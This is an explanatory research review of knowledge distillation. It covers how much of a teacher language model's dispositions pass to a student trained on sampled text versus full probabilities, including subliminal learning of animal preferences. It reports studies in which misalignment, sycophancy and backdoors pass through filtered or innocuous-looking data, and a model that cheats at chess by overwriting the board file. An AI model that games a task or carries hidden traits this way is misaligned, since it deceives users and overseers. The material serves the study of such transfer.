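# How much of a teacher model's dispositions survive when only sampled text is passed on

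## Teachers, students and dispositions

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading AI laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. The aim is to pass on skills, but a student can also pick up preferences, habits and values, sometimes from data that never mentions them. In the best-known case, from Alex Cloud and colleagues, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too.

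How much of a teacher's dispositions a student acquires may depend on what the student is trained on. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, then selects one. Some students learn from those probabilities and others learn only from the text. Outsiders can usually get only text from a company's model, so it matters how much of the teacher's dispositions text alone can transmit, and how much more the probabilities add.

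### From a prompt to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. Given a prompt, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. The resulting probabilities, one for each token and adding up to 1, are the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

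Temperature changes how often a model samples less likely tokens. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the most likely token rises to 87% and the least likely falls to 2%, while at temperature 2 they are at 51% and 19%. At temperatures close to zero, the model picks the most likely token practically every time.

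Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the first two tokens in the example already cover 91%, so the third drops out and the other two rescale to 73% and 27%. This keeps rare nonsense out of the text, but it also means that the third token never appears, even though its original probability was 9%.

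### Fine-tuning and distillation

Developers make a base model by pretraining a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to turn the base model into an assistant or teach it a specialty. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

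Much of the research on inherited traits uses LoRA. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses it at ranks from 1 to 32 and, like most earlier work, starts the teacher and the student from the same base model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, by fine-tuning or some other intervention, and then test whether an untouched copy of the base model acquires the trait from the teacher's output.

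Distillation is older than chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small image and speech classifiers on soft targets, the probabilities that large classifiers gave to each possible answer. Even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. A classifier is slightly likely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, but the label "BMW" omits that difference. In one test they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained machine translation students on whole sentences written by the teacher. They kept only the best translation their search found for each sentence, which on average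 held 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English and 2.3% for Thai and English. On English to German, this still worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. So, at least for skills, training a student on more of the teacher's distribution does not always produce a better student.

Hard-label distillation, as later researchers practice it, is close to Kim and Rush's recipe but usually uses sampled text instead of the single best output. The student trains only on the tokens the teacher produced, so the method is ordinary fine-tuning on model-written data. In soft-label distillation, the student typically trains on the same text, but at every position the training pushes its next-token distribution toward the teacher's. Storing a full distribution for every position takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the most probable tokens. Dubiński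 and colleagues kept the top 32.

In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that the method is attractive because a student that makes a mistake halfway through a solution needs guidance from that point, and teacher-written answers don't cover that situation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, call the method a standard component of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished product.

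### Who can get at the probabilities

A developer with its own teacher can use any of these methods, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, because whoever runs the weights can read the probabilities. Matching distributions directly also requires a vocabulary common to teacher and student, or some way of translating between their two vocabularies.

Customers of closed models mostly get text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. This covers every request to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, because customers cannot turn reasoning off in those models, but they can in some cheaper ones, such as GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells customers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language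 page on calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists log-probabilities as "ignored".

AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's page for a slightly older model, lists the exact limits: temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k must be unset. As a side effect, although customers receive only sampled text, it is close to a plain sample from the model's distribution, with only about the last 1% of probability cut off at each step.

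Outsiders have still used this channel heavily. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Text-only access also allows some kinds of on-policy training. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines methods in which the student writes its own answers and gets feedback derived from the teacher's written ones. Song and Zheng point out that such methods reward a response as a whole and do not reconstruct the missing token probabilities.

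### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way over a range of situations. For example, OpenAI warns developers in its guide that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. This tendency can show up in a coding job or a request for a travel plan, and neither asking nor guessing is the single correct response.

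A skill has a standard of success. For example, a model counting how often the letter "e" occurs in a string of words gets the number either right or wrong. A writing style concerns the form of an answer, such as Astra's tendency to use lists, tables and Markdown, which the same guide mentions. A stored fact is a single piece of information, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and makes no difference to most of what a model does.

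These categories can overlap. A tendency to use lists, for example, could fairly be called a shallow disposition. Skill and disposition are easier to tell apart, and the distinction matters more, because a model may be able to do something but rarely do it. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model plays a game of chess that it can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the board. Their ordinary model cheated in 10.9% of games before any training, so it already had some of the skill. A student that cheats far more often has therefore probably changed mainly in its willingness to cheat.

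People who distill a teacher model usually want its skills and may not mind if the student also picks up its style. Unwanted dispositions are more worrying, because a willingness to cheat or give dangerous advice can go unnoticed until a situation triggers it.

### Measuring how much survives

Researchers test whether a disposition has passed to the student by asking it questions related to the trait. For a simple preference, they can ask directly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses teachers with a favorite color and then asks the students for theirs. A teacher instructed to love emerald can raise a student's probability of answering "green" by more than its probability of answering "emerald", so a test that measured only "emerald" answers would miss most of the effect.

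Measuring broader dispositions takes more questions and a grader. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, study teachers that give harmful answers. They test models on four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries) in three fields (medicine, finance and sports), with 400 test prompts for each of the twelve combinations. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it is safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish, which clumsy fine-tuning can produce and which would otherwise look like misalignment.

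A high score after training is weak evidence on its own, because fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's behavior. Careful experiments therefore include a control student, trained in the same way on the output of a teacher without the trait. Dubiński and colleagues did this with letter counting, which is a skill, but the same logic applies to dispositions. Their teacher, fine-tuned to count letters, scored 97.6% on the counting test. It answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on the test. The control student, trained on the original model's answers with the same prompts, settings and random seed, scored 26.6%. So the improvement came from something in the teacher's answers, not from the extra training.

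Training on a control teacher's output can also change a student's behavior. In the chess experiment, students trained on number sequences from control teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Comparing the cheating teacher's students only with the original model would therefore have understated that teacher's effect.

To compare one experiment with another, it helps to have a single figure. The transfer ratio is the student's gain over its baseline divided by the teacher's gain over the same baseline:

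$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{baseline}}{\text{teacher} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, the teacher in 90% and the student in 50%, the student has gained 40 points and the teacher 80, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 0 means that the student gained nothing, and 1 means that it shows the trait as often as its teacher. The letter-counting student gained 16.8 points and its teacher 70.3, a ratio of about 0.24.

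Dividing by the teacher's gain makes sense because teachers with stronger preferences tend to produce students with stronger preferences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports on 102 small teacher models that preferred dogs and whose students learned from hard labels. The strength of the teacher's preference alone explained 73.8% of the variance in how the students ranked.

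The ratio depends on the scale, sometimes heavily. With a baseline of 1%, a teacher at 90% and a student at 20%, the student has covered about 21% of the distance in percentage points. In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, it has covered about 47%, because going from 1% to 20% is a large change in odds. Percentage points are better suited to measuring how often users will meet the behavior. Log-odds show more of what has changed inside the model when the trait is still rare.

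Sampling cut-offs can also hide rare traits. Suppose a student, asked for its favorite animal, answers dog with probability 50%, cat with 30%, dolphin with 12% and owl with 4%, with the rest spread over other answers. With top-p at 0.9, only the first three can be sampled, since they cover 92%, and owl never appears. If owl had a probability of 0.1% before training, that probability has risen forty-fold while the sampled rate has stayed at zero. A little more training may push owl past the cut-off, and the trait then seems to appear suddenly, even though the student's next-token distribution would have shown the rise earlier.

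Even without a cut-off, small shifts are hard to find by sampling. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains students on the scores of a judge model that has a favorite animal. A typical effect in that paper changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by a factor of about 1.07. Raising an answer's odds by that factor would move its probability from 10% to roughly 10.6%. Detecting that difference by counting answers would take about 19,000 answers from each model, even at the loose standard of two standard errors. Reading the probabilities directly shows the difference at once, but checking that it comes from the judge still takes repeated training runs.

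A trait is easy to measure from probabilities when a single word reveals it. Bad medical advice can take many forms, so no single word identifies it. A student might start its answer just as the original model would and go wrong in the fourth sentence. For dispositions of this kind, researchers still have to sample whole answers and grade them, and they can miss a weak tendency if they sample too few.

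## What sampled text reveals and what full probabilities reveal

At each position, a student trained on text gets one token sampled from the teacher's next-token distribution, while a student trained on probabilities gets the whole distribution. With enough samples, the two students should learn much the same thing. The number needed depends on how the trait changes the teacher's distribution and on what is done to the text before training.

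### Three losses

A training method needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from what the developer wants and that each training step tries to reduce. Write $c$ for a context (the prompt plus the text so far), and $p_T(v \mid c)$ and $p_S(v \mid c)$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ in that context. Hard-label distillation uses the cross-entropy loss, the ordinary loss of pretraining and fine-tuning:

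$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a text by the teacher, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such texts. The loss is low when the student gives high probabilities to the tokens that the teacher produced. Soft-label distillation uses the same text but compares the two distributions at every position:

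$$L_{\text{soft}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With the teacher first, as here, it is the forward KL, and with the student first it is the reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation:

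$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

For this loss, the student writes the text. Askin and colleagues, who compare all three losses, estimate it from the sampled tokens alone, as $\log p_S(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t)$, which requires one teacher probability per position.

The third loss differs from the second in both which model writes the text and the direction of the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that these are separate choices. A developer could also use forward KL on the student's text, or reverse KL on the teacher's.

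### The same target with more noise

Training adjusts the student's weights using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss. For soft labels in a single context, the gradient on the logit of token $v$ is $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$. When the teacher's probability for a token is higher than the student's, this gradient is negative, so training raises the token's logit and tends to raise the student's probability for it.

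For a hard label, the sampled token takes the place of the teacher's distribution. The gradient is $p_S(v) - 1$ if the teacher drew $v$, and $p_S(v)$ if it drew something else. Since the teacher draws $v$ with probability $p_T(v)$, the average is

$$p_T(v)\,\big(p_S(v) - 1\big) + \big(1 - p_T(v)\big)\,p_S(v) = p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

The hard-label gradient is an unbiased estimate of the soft-label gradient on the same text, meaning that it equals the soft-label gradient when averaged over tokens sampled from the teacher. For this reason, Zucchet and Linderman treat all next-token training, including pretraining, as forward-KL distillation from samples. In pretraining, the "teacher" is whatever process produced the text.

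But the estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a trait raises one token from 10% to 11% in some context and lowers all the others in proportion, while the student is still at the original 10%. The soft-label gradient on that token is −0.01 every time. The hard-label gradient is −0.9 when the teacher draws the token and +0.1 when it doesn't. These values average −0.01, but their standard deviation is 0.31, or 31 times the signal. It takes almost 1,000 draws to bring the noise in the average down to the size of the signal.

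Sampling noise can also slow a student down. At any given weights, the hard-label and soft-label gradients have the same average, but the hard-label gradients are noisier. The widely used Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Noise increases that size, so Adam takes smaller steps in the useful direction. After the same number of steps at the same learning rate, a hard-label student may therefore be well behind a soft-label student with the same target.

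A middle course between one draw and the full distribution is to take several draws at each position. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) stores 50 draws per position, which contain about 12 different tokens on average. The paper proves that any unbiased sample of the teacher's distribution preserves the average gradient, so this holds even for a single draw. For a student with 300 million parameters, the gradient from the stored draws was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient, and the student reached the same loss, 2.75, as one trained on full distributions. Sampling therefore loses little with enough draws.

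### From 10% to 11%

The KL divergence also measures how much evidence a sample carries. If the token's true probability is 11%, each draw provides on average

$$0.11 \ln \frac{0.11}{0.10} + 0.89 \ln \frac{0.89}{0.90} \approx 0.00054 \text{ nats}$$

of evidence for 11% over 10%. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 require $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, and so about 5,500 draws from that one context. In that many draws the token should appear 605 times instead of 550, a difference of roughly two and a half standard deviations. Soft labels show the 11% at one look.

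Few training sets contain 5,500 continuations of the same context, because almost every context is unique after the first few words of a text. If the tilt in each context were unrelated to the tilt in the others, sampled text would reveal practically nothing about any one tilt.

However, evidence adds up across contexts. If the trait tilts some token by the same amount at each of 100,000 positions, the text carries about 54 nats of evidence, which corresponds to odds of more than $10^{23}$ to 1. The total varies by about 10 nats from one sample to the next, so luck hardly matters. This would even be enough to identify the trait among a million equally likely candidates, which takes only about 14 nats.

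These figures assume a learner that can treat 100,000 tiny shifts in probability as one pattern. If the token that the trait makes more likely at each position is already specified, only the strength of the pattern is unknown, and 100,000 tokens would determine it to within about 10%. A learner that treated every context separately would have to estimate 100,000 unknowns from one sampled token each. A neural network is between these extremes because it uses the same weights in every context, so one small change in the weights shifts probabilities at many positions together. The student can use the evidence if training can produce a weight change that causes roughly the same pattern of shifts as the teacher's trait.

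### When the text no longer matches the distribution

All of this requires fresh draws from the teacher's actual distribution, and in practice developers often work with something else.

With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the student's target puts 100% on that token. A rise from 10% to 11% then does not affect the text unless it changes which token is most likely. Truncation is milder, setting the student's target to zero for the unlikely tokens and scaling up the rest. A lower temperature also changes the target. If the other 90% in the running example belongs to a single token, then at temperature 0.5 the 10% and 11% become 1.2% and 1.5%, and the evidence per draw falls by about 40%. More text does not correct any of these biases, because the additional text is biased in the same way.

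Filtering is more selective. If a developer discards every text that mentions owls, the hard-label student learns how the teacher writes in texts that never mention them. In a context where the teacher would answer "owl" 4% of the time, the student's target probability for "owl" is zero. Phrases that often precede a mention of owls also become rarer in the remaining data, because many of the texts containing them were discarded.

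With soft labels, by contrast, the filter determines which contexts remain, but the label at each one is still the teacher's complete distribution, including 4% for "owl".

Repeating the same text causes another problem, because the unbiasedness argument averages over new draws and a second pass adds none. A student that trains for long enough on ten draws from one context will fit the frequencies of those ten draws. A token with a probability of 11% has a 31% chance of not appearing among them. Repetition is much less of a problem with soft labels, since every context already comes with its complete label. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that in on-policy training with soft labels, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 distinct texts.

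### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation the student chooses the tokens, so their frequencies say nothing directly about the teacher. The information is in the teacher's scores.

This makes the sampled version of the loss easy to get wrong. Zucchet and Linderman show that the student would learn nothing if one simply differentiated $\log p_S - \log p_T$ for a sampled token. The teacher's term drops out because it does not depend on the student's weights, and the remaining term averages to zero. The correct estimate uses the log-ratio as a multiplier, as in reinforcement learning. Each token gets a reward of $\log p_T - \log p_S$, and training makes tokens with higher rewards more likely.

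In the running example, the student draws the token in question 10% of the time and earns a reward of 0.095. Any other token earns −0.011. The average gradient on the token's logit is −0.0096, nearly the same as with soft labels, but the standard deviation is only 0.025. Averaging seven draws reduces the noise to the size of the signal, compared with nearly a thousand draws for hard labels. The rewards shrink as the two models become more alike, whereas a hard-label gradient is always either −0.9 or +0.1, however small the difference between the models.

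The example is an easy case for the method, though, because its two models differ in only one respect. A real teacher's probabilities may differ from the student's on thousands of tokens. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify (2026)* gives a formula in which the variance of the sampled loss grows with the spread of the log-ratios across the vocabulary. According to *KL for a KL (2026)*, this noise can make training unstable. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary removes the noise caused by token sampling, but it involves about 150,000 entries at every position for a model such as Qwen3.

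For slight traits the direction of the KL divergence makes little difference, since forward and reverse KL have almost the same gradient when the two distributions are close. For behavior that the student almost never shows, it makes a large one. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the reverse-KL gradient on a logit:

$$p_S(v)\left[\log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right]$$

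The reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by $p_S(v)$, so it is tiny when the student gives the token a tiny probability. Suppose the teacher gives a token 30% and the student gives it 0.1%, and both models give the other tokens the same relative probabilities. The forward-KL gradient is then about −0.3 and the reverse-KL gradient about −0.006, one fiftieth as large.

Piskorz and colleagues tested whether an incidental habit would transfer by telling a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept writing in English. Students trained with the other three combinations of text source and KL direction switched almost completely to Spanish. The researchers suspect that when the teacher continues a student's English text, it still gives English words high probabilities, so the student can match it without changing language. Askin and colleagues, however,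 found that misalignment does pass to students through on-policy training, in which students train on their own text.

### Ranking the channels

One can rank the channels by how much of the teacher's distribution each training example exposes.

| Channel | What the student gets | The rise from 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which of two answers the teacher prefers | Shows only if it affects which answer wins |
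| Sampled token | One draw per position | About 5,500 draws for odds of 20 to 1 |
| Sampled token with its probability | One draw and one exact number | Exact once that token comes up, after about 9 draws on average |
| Top K probabilities | K exact numbers per position | Exact at one look, if the token is in the top K and the numbers are not rescaled |
| Full distribution | An exact number for every token | Exact at one look |

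In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) worked out how fast a student can learn from three of these channels. For $S$ possible contexts, $A$ possible tokens and $n$ samples, the smallest error a student can guarantee shrinks like $\sqrt{SA/n}$ with sampled tokens alone, like $SA/n$ if each sampled token comes with its probability, and like $S/n$ with full distributions. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over contexts.

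With 100 contexts, 1,000 tokens and a target error of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give a billion samples for text, ten million for text with probabilities and ten thousand for full distributions. With full distributions, the only remaining error comes from contexts that never appeared in the sample. The formulas assume a learner that treats every context separately, so a network that pools evidence across contexts may need far fewer samples. They also show how much a learner depends on pooling when it has only text.

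In the middle channel, the teacher's probability for each sampled token helps only with a suitable loss. Zhao and Zhu prove that if the hard-label loss is weighted by this probability, a student trained on ever more samples of one context approaches the square of the teacher's distribution, rescaled to add up to 1. This happens because the teacher's probabilities count twice, once in how often a token appears and again in its weight. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the student would give them 87%, 11% and 2%, the same as sampling from the teacher at temperature 0.5.

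Preference labels rank lowest, but they can still transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model then computed how much more likely it was to produce each sequence when it was told that it loved, for example, cats. The sequences with the largest and smallest increases became the preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favor one answer over another. Compared with a control, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 on the researchers' scale. A student trained on numbers written by a cat-loving teacher gained 6.5. Reversing the labels lowered the preference by 7.9.

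The effect was weaker for pandas, and it was much smaller for cats with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The researchers describe the channel as one bit per comparison, but this understates it, because choosing the best and the worst of five sequences has 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The method also required access to the judge's probabilities, so a judge that only writes its verdicts might transmit less. Still, selection from a large pool can have a strong effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization (2026)* describes subsets of an existing preference dataset, selected with the help of a prompted teacher, that made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned.

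The ranking is not strict, and top-K probabilities are the main exception. Developers use them to save space. Anshumann and colleagues calculate that, with Llama 3's vocabulary, full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes. But a plain top-K loss has the same bias as truncated text. The loss is lowest when the student scales up the top K probabilities to sum to 1 and gives every other token zero. By contrast, tokens sampled without truncation can still come from the tail of the distribution.

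In one comparison, a student that used the teacher's top 12 tokens finished with a loss of 2.87, worse than the 2.81 of a student that trained on the same web text with no teacher. The gradient from the top 12 tokens was 58 degrees away from the full-distribution gradient, while the gradient from random draws that yielded the same number of tokens was only 4 degrees away. With the top 300 tokens, the angle was still 30 degrees.

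One remedy is to add an entry for the combined probability of all tokens outside the top K. With K = 50, this reduced the loss from 2.80 to 2.77. The student then learns the tail's total probability, but not how the teacher divides it among individual tokens. If a trait has raised "owl" from the 2,000th most likely token to the 200th, the change will barely affect a top-50 label.

### Words that never appear in the text

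Full distributions contain information that no amount of filtered text contains directly. Suppose a trait raises the probability of "owl" from 0.01% to 0.1% in a certain context. In unfiltered text, each draw carries about 0.0014 nats on average, more than twice as much as in the earlier example, because each appearance of a word that has become ten times more likely is strong evidence of the trait. A filter that discards every text containing "owl" removes all of that evidence, since it depends on how often the word appears. The soft label still includes the 0.1% at that position, and soft labels elsewhere include any other small probabilities the teacher gives to "owl".

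*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested how much this matters for animal preferences. The students continued passages of ordinary text, and the researchers screened out the target animal and words associated with it. The teacher still placed tokens related to the animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. The researchers then restricted the loss to the teacher's top ten tokens and removed 43 tokens from it, the various spellings of ten animal names. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level. This means much of the preference had passed through the names of animals that did not appear in the text. The rest came through other tokens, some of which may have been close to the animal in meaning.

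Soft labels can also reveal specific items that a teacher has memorized. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on randomly labeled data, which they could learn only by memorizing. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for part of the data and tested them on the rest.

In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear classifier with two classes, and its logit for an example is a weighted sum of the example's features. Each logit gives the student one exact equation for the teacher's weights, and with as many independent equations as weights, the student can solve for all of them. It then has a copy of the teacher, so it can also reproduce labels it was never shown. A class label alone shows only which side of the teacher's decision boundary an example is on.

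The effect also appeared in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorize 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes, and made soft labels at a temperature of 20. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The high temperature matters because it makes differences among the unlikely classes visible. At temperatures near zero, a soft label becomes a hard one and the leak disappears. The result therefore applies more to greedy output than to sampled text, since many draws at a temperature of 20 would carry the same information as the soft labels, only more slowly.

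In smaller networks, setting the lowest entries of each soft label to zero made the students worse at recovering the hidden labels, and Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that top-K distillation may block this kind of leak. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, animal preferences transferred most strongly when the loss kept only the top 5 to 30 tokens. Memorized facts may depend on the small probabilities that top-K labels leave out, while a strong preference can appear among the most likely tokens.

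## Traits passed on through unrelated-looking data

In principle, sampled text can reveal a trait it never mentions if the student can pool weak evidence from many positions. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait, even when the data consists only of lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

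### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, saying that owls were its favorite animal. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and threw away every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed between 23% and 38% of the data. The researchers then trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and asked it for its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

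Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that*, report that students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a larger effect for cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and 67.7% afterwards, averaged over six runs. The runs differed a lot, so the 95% confidence interval for the post-training average is wide, from 49% to 86%.

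A system prompt about loving cats changes the lists of numbers a teacher model writes more than one might expect. Blank and colleagues measured how well Qwen predicted the cat teacher's lists with and without the cat prompt, and found that the prompt improved the prediction by 0.141 nats per token. At that rate, about 20 tokens, or a handful of numbers, give odds of 20 to 1 that the teacher had the prompt. Some of that improvement is probably not specific to cats and would come with any system prompt.

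The main control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote for the same prompts with no special instruction. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the owl teacher's numbers across all of its answers, so the student saw the same numbers in an order unrelated to the prompt or the neighboring numbers. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, shuffling sharply reduced the transfer, and Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found the same in Qwen and Gemma models. Most of the signal in these models is therefore in how the numbers follow one another, not in a few specific numbers.

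Very small models may be different. In Pythia-160M and two of its variants, students that trained on random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students that trained on the teacher's real lists, compared with 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. But the Pythia teachers usually stopped after a single number, so their lists had little order to lose.

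A teacher can also get its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, but less of the trait then seems to pass to the student. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. After nine epochs (passes through the data), its student named cats in 19.2% of answers.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models in this way. Blank and colleagues got the same result within a single model family. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on numbers generated by the 7B teacher that preferred cats, and the students' preference for cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points. Researchers have since found exceptions, but the effect is still most reliable when the teacher and student share a base model.

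### Code, reasoning and paraphrases

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to math problems instead of numbers. For code, they removed every answer that named the animal, then asked another model to look for subtler references. Students still picked up the preferences, although transfer was much stronger for some animals than for others. Blank and colleagues also found transfer when they repeated the code experiment with a stricter filter.

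Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the filtered lists also became misaligned. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have since passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only after a certain trigger.

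Models learn mostly from ordinary prose, which is harder to test than numbers or code because a teacher that loves dolphins might choose slightly different things to write about. Gisler and colleagues therefore fixed the content in advance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, and the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, only paraphrased them. The researchers instructed the teacher in its system prompt to love a certain animal and fill its answers with that love, and in the task to preserve the original meaning. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no keywords related to the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

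Students of the dolphin teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher without a system prompt, and students of the eagle teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points) were small, and the 3.6-point gain for owls could have been noise. The statistical tests compare answers across the 50 questions, so they don't show how much the results would change with a new set of paraphrases.

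In a second test, the sentences insulted the animal. The dolphin teacher had to paraphrase claims that dolphins are vicious bullies, yet its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The eagle student's preference for eagles rose by 12.8. When a teacher with no system prompt paraphrased the same insults, its students chose dolphins and eagles about as often as the untrained model did, so repeated exposure to text about the animals does not by itself explain the effect.

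The 18-point gain probably didn't come from the loving teacher softening the insults. Gisler and colleagues had a second model recheck the accepted paraphrases, then read the ones it flagged. They found only 7 softened or reversed insults for dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted samples, and 2 for eagles, although no human checked the whole sample.

The insults did not make the control students dislike dolphins either, so the result does not establish that a teacher's preference overrides the plain meaning of the text. As Gisler and colleagues point out, paraphrasing may do little to shift a model's preferences in either direction, and hostile content might still block the transfer in a task that asks for opinions.

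Blank and colleagues found the effect with other paraphrases and another model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acquired a preference for tigers from paraphrases of Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers.

### What passes, and how much

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a tendency unrelated to any topic, that of choosing a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. Students picked up this tendency in seven of the eight models tested. However, the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10, and nobody would notice the smallest in use.

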